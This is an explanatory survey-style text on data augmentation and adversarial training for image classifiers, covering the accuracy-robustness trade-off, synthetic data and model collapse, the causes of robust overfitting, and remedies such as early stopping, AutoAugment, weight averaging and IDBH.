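
Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and the true weights are (1, 0), so the second input is irrelevant. When several pairs of weights fit the training data, the learner picks the smallest, meaning the pair with the lowest θ₁² + θ₂². In the test data the two inputs are uncorrelated, and their squares average 1 and 4. The average squared error is then

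$$\text{error} = (\theta_1 - 1)^2 + 4\,\theta_2^2$$

With no training data, the learner picks (0, 0) and the error is 1. If we add the example x = (1, 1) with its exact label, 1, any two weights that sum to 1 fit it, and the learner picks the smallest such pair, (0.5, 0.5). The error rises to 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.25.

The new example halved the mistake in the first weight, from 1 to 0.5. It also introduced a mistake of 0.5 in the second weight, which had been exactly right, and mistakes there count four times as much. With these true weights, adding the example raises the error whenever the second input's mean square is more than three times the first's. (Raghunathan and colleagues use three inputs, with one ordinary training example that determines the third weight. The other two weights behave as they do here.)

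The argument assumes exact labels, a linear model, and a learner that prefers small weights and still has a choice of weights after augmentation. It also needs a mismatch between that preference and the test data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that any one of three conditions is enough to rule out the harm:

- **The test data weight all directions equally.** If both mean squares were 1, the same example would lower the error from 1 to 0.5.
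- **The augmented data determine every weight.** Adding a second exact example, (1, −1) with label 1, leaves (1, 0) as the only solution, and the error drops to 0.
- **The only extra example lies along a principal axis of the test data.** Here the example (1, 0) corrects the first weight without disturbing the second.

This proof covers linear regression, so it shows that the harm is possible but not that it is common in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered a network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The drop shrank as the number of labelled images grew, which supports the explanation that limited data causes it. Random rotations and shifts, by contrast, raised a smaller network's clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%.

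One remedy for this loss of accuracy is robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images. The developer first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label the extra images, then trains a second model adversarially on the original and extra images. This keeps the second model's predictions close to the first's on typical inputs.

The same idea works in the two-weight example. Unlabelled inputs show that x₂ varies more than x₁, so changes in θ₂ affect the predictions more. Among the weights that fit the extra example, the learner now picks the pair whose predictions stay closest to those of the original model, which predicted 0 everywhere. It does this by minimising θ₁² + 4θ₂² subject to θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The solution is (0.8, 0.2), with an error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, well below the original model's error of 1.

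For linear regression with exact labels and unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the original model. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so robust self-training recovered about half of what adversarial training had lost.

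Label-preserving transforms can also lower accuracy by changing how often different kinds of images appear in the training data. *WeMix* (2020) proves, under conditions on the loss, that a model trained on data shifted in this way can perform worse than one trained on the original data alone. Generated images have the same problem because a generator only approximates the distribution of real images.

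### When generated images drift from real ones

Generated images can differ from real ones without lowering accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish real CIFAR-10 images from those of a diffusion model, and it was right more than 98% of the time. Yet the features that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier extracted from the two sets overlapped considerably, and adding the generated images improved classification. The differences that the first network detected apparently had little to do with an image's class.

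Some differences between generated and real images do matter. When the same team used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate microscope images of particular blood cells, the results looked very unlike real ones. The model did not reliably match terms such as "basophil" to the right kind of cell, so the images' labels were unreliable.

Even for everyday objects, a large pretrained generator can be a poor match for the dataset. Formulas fitted by Wang and colleagues imply that, with 25,000 real CIFAR-10 images, using generated images in place of another 25,000 would take about 25 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images per real image, but fewer than one per real image from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 itself. On ImageNet-100, by contrast, the pretrained generator did much better. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well each generator matched the dataset, because CIFAR-10's simple images are easier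 to learn from scratch than ImageNet's varied ones.

Kua and Song describe the trade-off with an upper bound on a classifier's excess error, meaning how far its error lies above the lowest that its architecture allows. With α generated images for each of n real ones, two of the terms are

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)\,n}}$$

Here d is the total variation distance between real and generated data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding generated images increases the first term, the error due to the mismatch, and reduces the second, the error due to having little data.

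The total falls only if d is small compared with 1/√n, which is about 0.005 for 45,000 images. Kua and Song estimated that d was at least about 0.03 for their diffusion model on CIFAR-10, yet the model's images still helped ConvNeXt-V2. The bound is therefore too loose to predict whether a particular mixture will help, and Kua and Song use it only to interpret trends. On five of their six datasets, generators that differed more from the real data tended to help less.

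How closely synthetic images match real ones can also vary by class. In *Beyond Real Data* (2025), a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced some classes more faithfully than others, which affected how well the classifier generalised on each. Average accuracy can hide this harm, as it hides the harm from crops.

The effect of the mixing ratio depends on whether synthetic images supplement real ones or replace them. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) kept the real images and tried thirty ratios for a model that counts branches on canola plants. The counting error fell from 1.069 with real images alone to a minimum of 0.988 with seven synthetic images per real one. The error varied little between ratios of 7 and 18, but above about 22 it was higher than with real images alone. Changing the mix of branch counts among the synthetic plants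 reduced the error further, to 0.912.

*Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) instead replaced real images with synthetic ones, in a fixed set of 2,240 images used to detect bubbles in an automated laboratory. Accuracy barely changed with up to 25% synthetic images and was at least 99.17% with 50% to 75%. Performance dropped markedly only when no real images remained. The task was easy and the developers had filtered out about a sixth of the synthetic images, so the result may not hold for harder problems, such as the embryo grading described earlier.

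A developer who tests only on generated images won't see any of this harm. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) collected images from four modern generators, including FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. It did badly on real images, but no test on synthetic images would have revealed this. An ordinary developer wouldn't build such a classifier, but the result shows that a good score on generated images doesn't guarantee a good score on real ones.

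### Repeated training on model output

Generated data can do more damage when each new generator is trained on the previous one's output. Performance may then get worse with each round, which researchers call model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it more precisely as an error significantly larger than training on the same amount of natural data would give. Developers can create this loop unintentionally by training generators on data from the web, which contains more and more generated content.

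Rare cases are often lost first. Suppose 1% of frog photographs show the frog from below, and each generator learns from 100 images. Even if the generator copies frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that its training images include no such view. In that case it can't produce one, and neither can any later generator trained only on its output. Keeping the original photographs in every training set prevents this particular loss.

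Experiments and theory broadly support keeping real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but reports that accumulating real data instead of replacing it can reduce collapse. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested mixtures with up to 50% synthetic data and found that performance remained stable with 10% to 20% over one to three rounds. The best-known demonstration of collapse, by Shumailov and colleagues, used no outside data over five to ten rounds, a much harsher test than ordinary augmentation.

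Researchers disagree more about whether a small share of synthetic data does lasting harm in a single round. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) discusses "strong model collapse", in which even a small synthetic share leaves an error that more data can't remove. For example, in a simple regression where the true slope is 1 but 10% of the examples come from a generator with a slope of 0.5, the fitted slope approaches 0.95 however large the mixed dataset becomes. The paper shows that training in two stages, instead of on the mixture, can avoid this.

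Earlier work found that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) disputes how far such results apply to large language models. In its larger experiments, one round of training on synthetic data did not necessarily harm the model, and mixing the right kind of synthetic data with natural text brought substantial benefits. However, training on textbook-style synthetic data showed patterns of collapse.

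The two positions are compatible because an error of 0.05 in the slope hardly matters while scarce data cause much larger errors. It becomes the main problem once there are enough real examples to estimate the slope more accurately than that.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulating data can't improve performance from one round to the next, even if it prevents collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) studies the more favourable case in which fresh real data arrive in every round, and looks for the mixing ratio that gives the lowest long-run error. A developer with a fixed set of frog photographs has no fresh real data to add, and can only keep the originals in the training set and test on real photographs that neither the classifier nor the generator was trained on.

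## What robust overfitting is and why it happens

The losses described so far were mainly in clean accuracy, whereas robust overfitting reduces robust accuracy. During adversarial training, a model's robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then falls, even as its robust accuracy on training images continues to rise. Clean test accuracy usually keeps improving, so a developer who monitors only that figure won't notice the decline.

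### The learning curve

Rice and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2020 and measured it on four datasets. For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide ResNet for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, to a tenth at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Training looked normal until the first cut. Robust test error, the share of attacked test images that the network misclassifies, then dropped briefly to a low of 43.2% but climbed to 51.4% by the end, even though robust training error kept falling.

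The table shows test errors in per cent at the epoch with the lowest robust error and averaged over the last five epochs of training. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Bound | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best epoch | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
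| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

Clean error fell slightly on the first three datasets while robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points. On ImageNet, clean error rose too. Rice and colleagues continued training a published network for that dataset, and its errors fluctuated a lot between epochs (the final robust error had a standard deviation of about 9 points), so the size of the rise is uncertain.

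The learning rate affects when robust overfitting starts, but a gentler schedule doesn't prevent it. When Rice and colleagues lowered the rate gradually, robust error followed a smoother curve but still rose, and the best epoch was worse than with a sudden cut. On SVHN, the rise began before the first cut, probably because training started at a rate ten times lower.

Wider networks did not remove the gap either. Rice and colleagues found that extra width improved robust accuracy, but at every width they tried, the final network was clearly worse than the best earlier version.

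### Projected gradient descent

Rice and colleagues both trained and tested their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), the search introduced earlier. For each image x, it starts from a random perturbation d⁽⁰⁾ and repeats the update

$$d^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(d^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+d^{(t)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

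The sign function keeps only the direction in which each colour intensity should change to raise the loss, so each intensity moves up or down by the full step size α. The clip function then resets any value outside the bound ε to the nearest end of the allowed range.

Suppose the bound is 8, as is usual for CIFAR-10, and the step size is 2. If the perturbation of one intensity starts at −3 and raising it always increases the loss, the next five values are −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The sixth step would give 9, which the program clips to 8. Ten steps can move the perturbation by up to 20, which is more than the 16 between the two ends of the range. In a real network, the best direction for one intensity can change between steps because it depends on all the other intensities.

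Adversarial training is slow because the program repeats this search for every parameter update, and a ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to each update.

### Similar effects

Developers can save most of that time by taking a single larger step, a method known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The risk is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses almost all its defence against PGD while still resisting the single-step attack. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like such a case, though it doesn't use the term. By the end of training, its FGSM-trained network classified 94.2% of test images correctly under the single-step attack, but only 1.5% under ten-step PGD. The network classified only 75.4% of unaltered images correctly, so the single-step attack was apparently making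 images easier to classify.

Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting can occur separately. Rice and colleagues avoided catastrophic overfitting by reducing the FGSM step from 10/255 to 7/255, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% late in training. Running PGD on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because a network with robust overfitting still resists PGD on those images.

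Ordinary overfitting rarely lowers test accuracy much. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. After the learning rate was cut, the ordinary network's clean test accuracy fell only slightly, while the adversarially trained network's robust test accuracy fell rapidly.

Robust overfitting appears when one compares two epochs of the same adversarial training run. This also distinguishes it from the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which appears when one compares ordinary with adversarial training, as Raghunathan and colleagues did.

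The trade-off can exist without overfitting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training leaves a simplified transformer's clean performance a fixed amount below the optimum even with unlimited data, when there is no finite training set to overfit.

### Unsuitable labels and memorisation

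Besides the shape of the curve, an explanation of robust overfitting has to account for why clean accuracy is mostly unaffected and why the effect disappears when the perturbation bound is small. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained networks with bounds from 0 to 10/255 and found robust overfitting only at the larger ones.

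One explanation is label noise. A perturbed photograph of a cat may still look more like a cat than anything else, but it can be more ambiguous than the original. Adversarial training gives it the original label anyway. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this has the same effect as adding wrong labels. If the right answer for a set of perturbed cats is 90% "cat" and 10% other classes, labelling them all 100% "cat" amounts to mislabelling a tenth of them. Under smoothness conditions, they prove a lower bound on this noise. For small perturbations, the bound grows with the size of the perturbation, and it is lower when the original images are less ambiguous.

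In their most direct test, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a network that was already robust, and then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. With a large bound, such as 16/255, test error rose late in training. It did not rise with unaltered images or with random Gaussian noise of up to 80/255. Adversarial perturbations can therefore cause overfitting without being recomputed at each step, and large random changes to the pixels are not enough to cause it. In separate adversarial training runs, robust overfitting was weaker when they trained only on the images that a group of networks classified most confidently.

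Label noise would also explain why robust accuracy suffers more than clean accuracy. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), networks that fitted randomly assigned labels became much more vulnerable to attack, while their clean error grew far more slowly. For example, if one-dimensional inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network is wrong only in a region 0.02 wide that it created to fit a wrong label, its clean error is 2%. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1 can push them into that region from either side, so the robust error is 22%.

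Dong, Liu and Shang also trained networks for much longer than usual. With a fixed learning rate, a relatively large network's robust test error rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs, a pattern called double descent. Researchers had seen this in ordinary training mainly when many labels were wrong. A medium-sized network's error rose after its best epoch and didn't fall again, and a small network's error never rose. Rice and colleagues had concluded from 200-epoch runs that robust overfitting and double descent were separate phenomena.

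Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) give a closely related explanation in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They argue that networks memorise one-hot labels, which assign 100% to one class and nothing to the others, even for perturbed images that lie close to another class, where such labels are unsuitable. They first confirmed that networks have enough capacity to do this by training them on completely random labels. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy, but PGD training failed because its gradients were unstable, so the ability to memorise also depends on the training method.

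They then trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by adversarial loss. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings. The same images are therefore hard for both networks, which suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from the images rather than from chance events in training.

Lee and colleagues identified the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. Robust test accuracy began to fall just as the network started to fit the hard images, after the learning-rate cut, while accuracy on the easy ones stayed the same. Both the improvement on hard images and the fall on test images were greater with larger bounds. The timing alone doesn't prove that fitting hard images caused the fall, but the team also found that removing hard images from training improved robustness.

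They prove, for a simple two-class model, that attacks add more difficulty to hard examples than to easy ones. Suppose a hard example has a score of 1 for the correct class, an easy one has a score of 5, and an attack lowers both by 1. The model turns a score z into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the gap between this probability and 1 helps determine how strongly the example changes the parameters. The attack widens the gap from 27% to 50% for the hard example, but only from 0.7% to 1.8% for the easy one. Hard examples therefore dominate training, and more so as the bound grows.

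### Small losses and shared features

Yu and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They repeated adversarial training without the examples whose loss fell in a chosen range. Removing examples with large losses, shortly before overfitting normally begins, didn't stop robust test accuracy from falling, but removing examples with small losses did. They argue that a strong attack should produce large losses, and that continuing to fit images on which the attack no longer works makes the network worse.

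In a further test, most of the overfitting came from examples whose losses became small only after the first learning-rate cut, not from those that were already easy. This narrows the disagreement, because these could well be the hard examples that Lee and colleagues saw networks start to fit at the same point. An example's loss is large before the network memorises it and small afterwards.

The experiment may not show that small-loss examples are harmful in themselves. If the program drops each example once its loss is small, the network can't fit any example very closely, so dropping them would stop memorisation even if they were harmless. The failure to prevent overfitting by removing large-loss examples is harder to reconcile with memorisation, because removing them should have worked if memorising the hardest examples were the whole cause.

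Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that late adversarial training, in reducing the loss further, drops features that classes share, even though these features would have helped on new images. Their example is wheels, which automobiles and trucks share. Wheels help the classifier rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of an automobile. A classifier that relied on wheels alone could at best give each of the two classes a probability of 50%, leaving a cross-entropy of about 0.69 however clearly it detected the wheels. To lower the loss further, it has to rely more on features found only in automobiles.

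To test this, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked test images, and how similar these contributions were between classes. The similarity increased until the network's best epoch, the 108th of 200, and had dropped considerably by the end. The drop was larger with larger bounds. In a network trained on softened labels from another network, the similarity barely changed and there was little robust overfitting.

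This evidence is correlational. Networks might become less robust because they drop shared features, or memorisation might cause both changes. Wei and colleagues expect memorisation to happen alongside the loss of shared features.

### The attack's objective

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the training objective. A developer wants to reduce the number of misclassified images, but PGD looks for the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy, which does not necessarily cause a misclassification.

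Suppose there are ten classes and two available perturbations. With the first, the network assigns a probability of 11% to the correct class, 9% to one other class and 10% to each of the remaining eight. With the second, it assigns 49% to the correct class and 51% to one other class. Only the second causes a mistake, but the first has the higher cross-entropy, 2.21 against 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore selects the first, and the network trains on an image it already classifies correctly instead of the one it misclassifies.

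Their alternative attack maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. A positive margin always means that the network has misclassified the image. The attack searches for one perturbation per wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. The network still trains by minimising cross-entropy on the resulting images, so the attacker and the defender no longer optimise the same quantity. Robey (2024) presents the same work as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

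When tested with ten-step PGD, standard training lost 6.8 points of robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints (saved versions of the network), while training with the margin attack lost only 0.3. Margin-attack training had a slightly worse best checkpoint than standard training, so its benefit came from avoiding the later decline. The size of that benefit depends on the attack used for testing, since the standard network lost only 1.7 points against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

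The objective can't be the whole cause, because PGD training with a small bound maximises the same cross-entropy and doesn't show robust overfitting.

Training on the worst perturbation may also be less stable. A tiny change in the parameters can change which perturbation is worst, so the gradient can jump. Dong, Xu and colleagues prove that this adds at most 2εK to the change in the gradient, where K measures how quickly the gradient varies with the input. *PRBench* (2025) describes a theory by Xiao and colleagues in which a similar term enlarges the upper bound on the generalisation gap and contributes to robust overfitting. A larger upper bound allows a larger gap but doesn't show that one will occur.

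Other theory explains why robust accuracy on new images is generally low. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for simple kinds of data. A shortage of data would explain a large gap between training and test robust accuracy, but it would not by itself explain why test performance first improves and then gets worse during training.

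### How the explanations fit together

Each explanation suggests a change to training, and several of these changes work. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent at the best and last checkpoints for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks and is usually harder to resist than PGD.

| Change to training | Source | Attack | Standard training, best → last | Changed training, best → last |
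|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels softened with an earlier network's predictions | Dong, Liu and Shang | AutoAttack | 47.35 → 41.42 | 49.05 → 48.80 |
| Penalty for departing from the network's own past predictions | Dong, Xu and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 52.64 → 44.92 | 55.79 → 54.83 |
| Small losses increased by perturbing the parameters | Yu and colleagues | AutoAttack | 47.99 → 42.08 | 50.70 → 50.32 |
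| Small losses increased by rescaling | Yu and colleagues | AutoAttack | 47.99 → 42.08 | 28.12 → 26.93 |
| Attack on the margin | Robey and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 46.74 → 39.90 | 45.67 → 45.39 |

Closing the gap is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, since rescaling the losses nearly closed the gap but left the network much easier to attack than standard training did. The results also weaken the claim that any one ingredient is enough to cause robust overfitting. Training with softened labels still used the cross-entropy attack, and training with the margin attack still used one-hot labels, but neither showed much robust overfitting.

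Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, propose a theory that connects several of the explanations. They trained 60 networks of each of several architectures, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. For a much larger architecture, the number was 1,559. Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable because the network can't represent the robust features that would justify their labels, even if the labels are correct.

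They then analysed a two-layer network that can represent one robust feature but not another. Some training examples contain only the feature that the network can't represent, together with random noise. If the label is fully confident, the network can lower the loss on these examples only by memorising their noise. The memorised noise eventually overwhelms the robust feature it had learned, so the network also fails on new examples that it could otherwise have handled.

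An uncertain label removes this pressure. For two classes, the update from an example is proportional to the network's probability minus the target. If a network gives 50% to an example it can't classify, the difference is 0.5 when the target is 100% and zero when the target is 50%. Experiments with distillation, in which one network learns from another's predictions, are consistent with this. Learning from a copy saved at its most robust epoch reduced robust overfitting, while learning from a copy saved at the end of training made it worse.

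On this account, the label-noise and memorisation explanations describe two parts of the same process. The label assigns more confidence to its class than the network's robust features can justify, and the network lowers its loss by memorising the examples, whose losses start large and end small, as Yu and colleagues observed. Dropping shared features could be another way for the network to become overconfident.

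The theory describes a much simpler case than a real network. It assumes that the network can't learn the second feature, and its training attacks change only the part of the input that contains a robust feature, not the noise. Unlearnable images also become rarer as networks grow, but robust overfitting does not clearly shrink. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, a large network lost 8.2 points under PGD and a ResNet-18 lost 7.9. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, which covers training sets with only a few unlearnable examples, but the number of such examples alone doesn't predict how much robustness a network will lose.

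Fitting every perturbed training image isn't always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can reach almost zero robust training loss and still have low robust test error, if the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation. When perturbations are small, the model learns much as it would on clean images, but beyond a certain size its robust generalisation fails. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiments, where robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation bounds.

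## Whether more augmentation prevents robust overfitting

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy after every epoch and keeping the network from the best one. This adds little work, so an augmentation meant to prevent robust overfitting is only worth using if it does better. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether any augmentation could outperform early stopping.

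### Early stopping against cutout and mixup

Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the network from the epoch with the lowest robust error on them. With a pre-activation ResNet-18, a close variant of the standard ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the epoch using the test images would have given 46.7%, so 1,000 held-out images were enough to find a good stopping point.

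They then trained the same network to the end with other remedies, each at its best setting. One was cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a random square of each image. The table shows robust test error in per cent. For early stopping, the "final" network is the one they selected using the 1,000 images.

| Remedy | Final network | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 |
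| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Weight decay | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 47.1 | 40.2 |

No remedy beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Weak settings of cutout and mixup did not prevent overfitting, and strong settings kept the network from fitting its training data well. Early stopping improved the results of both methods, but early stopping alone did almost as well, as the last column shows.

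The exception was adding 500,000 photographs "pseudo-labelled" by an ordinary classifier, as in robust self-training. The network's robust error fluctuated widely between epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, but did not rise steadily. Early stopping could therefore select an unusually good epoch, with an error of 40.2%. Rice and colleagues chose that epoch by test error, which slightly understates the error.

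They also showed how much the choice of epoch had distorted earlier comparisons. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on a larger network and looked like a substantial advance on PGD training. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error reached 50.6%. PGD training with early stopping had a robust error of 43.2%.

### Removing and adding transforms

Rice and colleagues had already trained their networks with random crops and flips. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, removed these transforms and found that robust overfitting got worse. With neither crops nor flips, robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training. Ordinary augmentation was already reducing overfitting, so they tried more of it.

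AutoAugment, combined with crops, flips and cutout, raised final robust accuracy against 100-step PGD from 44.86% to 55.18%. The best epoch with crops and flips alone scored 52.67%, so AutoAugment appeared to beat early stopping by 2.5 points.

Most of that advantage disappeared when Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, tested the same idea with AutoAttack, a stronger attack. AutoAugment ended training at 48.71% accuracy, against 48.21% for early stopping with crops and flips. They call the earlier result false security, because PGD had missed perturbations that AutoAttack could find on networks trained with AutoAugment. AutoAugment still reduced the late decline in accuracy from 5.7 points to 0.4.

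Tack and colleagues went on to add a penalty for inconsistency. For each training image, their program draws two random augmentations, attacks each one separately, and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(L_1 + L_2) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$$

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the two attacked images and p₁ and p₂ are the network's predictions for them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions agree. This method ended at 48.57% under AutoAttack, about a point above the best epoch of standard training (47.63%). It needs two attacks per image, but halving the number of epochs to compensate cost almost nothing.

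Other teams had found AutoAugment useless or harmful in adversarial training, and Tack and colleagues suspect the cause was those teams' loss function, TRADES. It trains on the clean image and penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked versions. With TRADES, AutoAugment gave a final accuracy of 46.03%, compared with 46.32% for crops and flips. The network's confidence also fell sharply, perhaps because the images had become too hard. Introducing AutoAugment only after epoch 100 raised the accuracy to 48.50%.

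### Weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, also used TRADES but changed which network they tested. Alongside the parameters θ that training adjusts, they kept a running average θ′ and updated it after every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

They trained θ as usual and tested θ′. With τ = 0.999, each new θ contributes 0.1% of the average, and its influence halves about every 693 steps, or roughly seven epochs at their batch size of 512.

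Averaging helps because networks from different steps make different mistakes. Suppose three images are attacked, and each of three saved versions of a network misclassifies a different one. On the two images a version gets right, the correct class leads by 2 points, and on the third it trails by 1. The correct class's average lead is then (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1 on every image, so the average gets all three right. A real attacker would search for new perturbations against the averaged network, so the benefit would be smaller.

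This example averages predictions, whereas θ′ averages parameters. The two are equivalent if the network's output is linear in its parameters, and Rebuffi and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks come close enough to this locally.

For averaging to help, the versions of the network also need to be about equally good. Robust overfitting makes each new version worse than the last, and the good ones gradually count for less in the running average. With crops alone, the averaged network therefore still overfitted. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level after the learning-rate cut. Three versions from one CutMix run had similar total accuracy, but on average each made 888 errors in 10,000 that the other two did not.

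On a wide ResNet with 36 million parameters, averaging raised robust accuracy from 53.66% to 54.44% with crops and from about 52.5% to 57.50% with CutMix. Without averaging, CutMix was slightly worse than crops, but with averaging it was about three points better. This explains how earlier teams could carefully test similar augmentations and find no benefit. Rebuffi and colleagues used early stopping throughout, so the gain is in addition to any benefit from that.

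Some augmentations benefited more than others. Mixup improved on crops by only 0.9 points and worked best when the blended image stayed close to one of the originals. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust networks need fine local detail, which blending destroys but pasting preserves within each patch. CutMix helped less on SVHN (57.32% against 56.83%), where a photograph often contains several digits.

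### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling asked whether a better choice of transforms could work without weight averaging. They measured the hardness of an augmentation with a network M that they had trained adversarially on unaugmented images:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

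If M scores 50% on the originals and 40% on rotated copies, the rotation's hardness is 1.25. Hardness is a version of affinity, described earlier, for attacked images.

They trained networks with 12 individual transforms, most of them at seven levels of hardness. Harder transforms generally reduced robust overfitting, but that did not always make the final network better. As hardness increased, robust accuracy rose up to a point while clean accuracy fell. Beyond that point, both fell because the network could no longer fit its training images.

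Diversity had no such drawback. Choosing each image's transform from a larger pool of equally hard ones shrank the gap and raised both kinds of accuracy. In cutout, placing the blank square at random in each image also worked much better than always keeping it in the same place.

They combined these lessons in an augmentation called IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"), which applies a random selection of flips, shifted crops, changes of colour or shape, and erased patches. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of a pre-activation ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at the best and final epochs.

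| Augmentation | Without weight averaging, best → final | With weight averaging, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 48.21 → 42.46 | 49.18 → 42.93 |
| Cutout | 49.18 → 47.75 | 50.18 → 48.76 |
| CutMix | 49.73 → 48.09 | 50.57 → 47.50 |
| AutoAugment | 49.15 → 48.71 | 49.53 → 49.59 |
| IDBH (stronger version) | 50.74 → 49.99 | 51.49 → 50.77 |

Without averaging, IDBH's final network beat early stopping with crops and flips by 1.8 points. That supports the claim in the paper's title, although early stopping would still have added 0.75 points. The comparison somewhat favours IDBH, because Li and Spratling tuned its settings for robustness but lacked the resources to do the same for AutoAugment.

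How hard the augmentation should be depends on the network. On a much narrower network, AutoAugment ended at 43.28%, below the 45.11% from early stopping with crops and flips. *AROID* (2023) therefore learns an augmentation policy during training and chooses transforms for each image. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) combines simple and complex augmentations, so that a network of limited size still trains on images close to the originals.

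Other experiments suggest that variety helps. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Of the transforms it tested singly, only changing the contrast improved robustness, and three clearly harmed it. Choosing transforms at random from a pool that included those three still improved robustness. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five augmentation methods and found that newer ones improved robustness only in combination with classical transforms such as flips and rotations.

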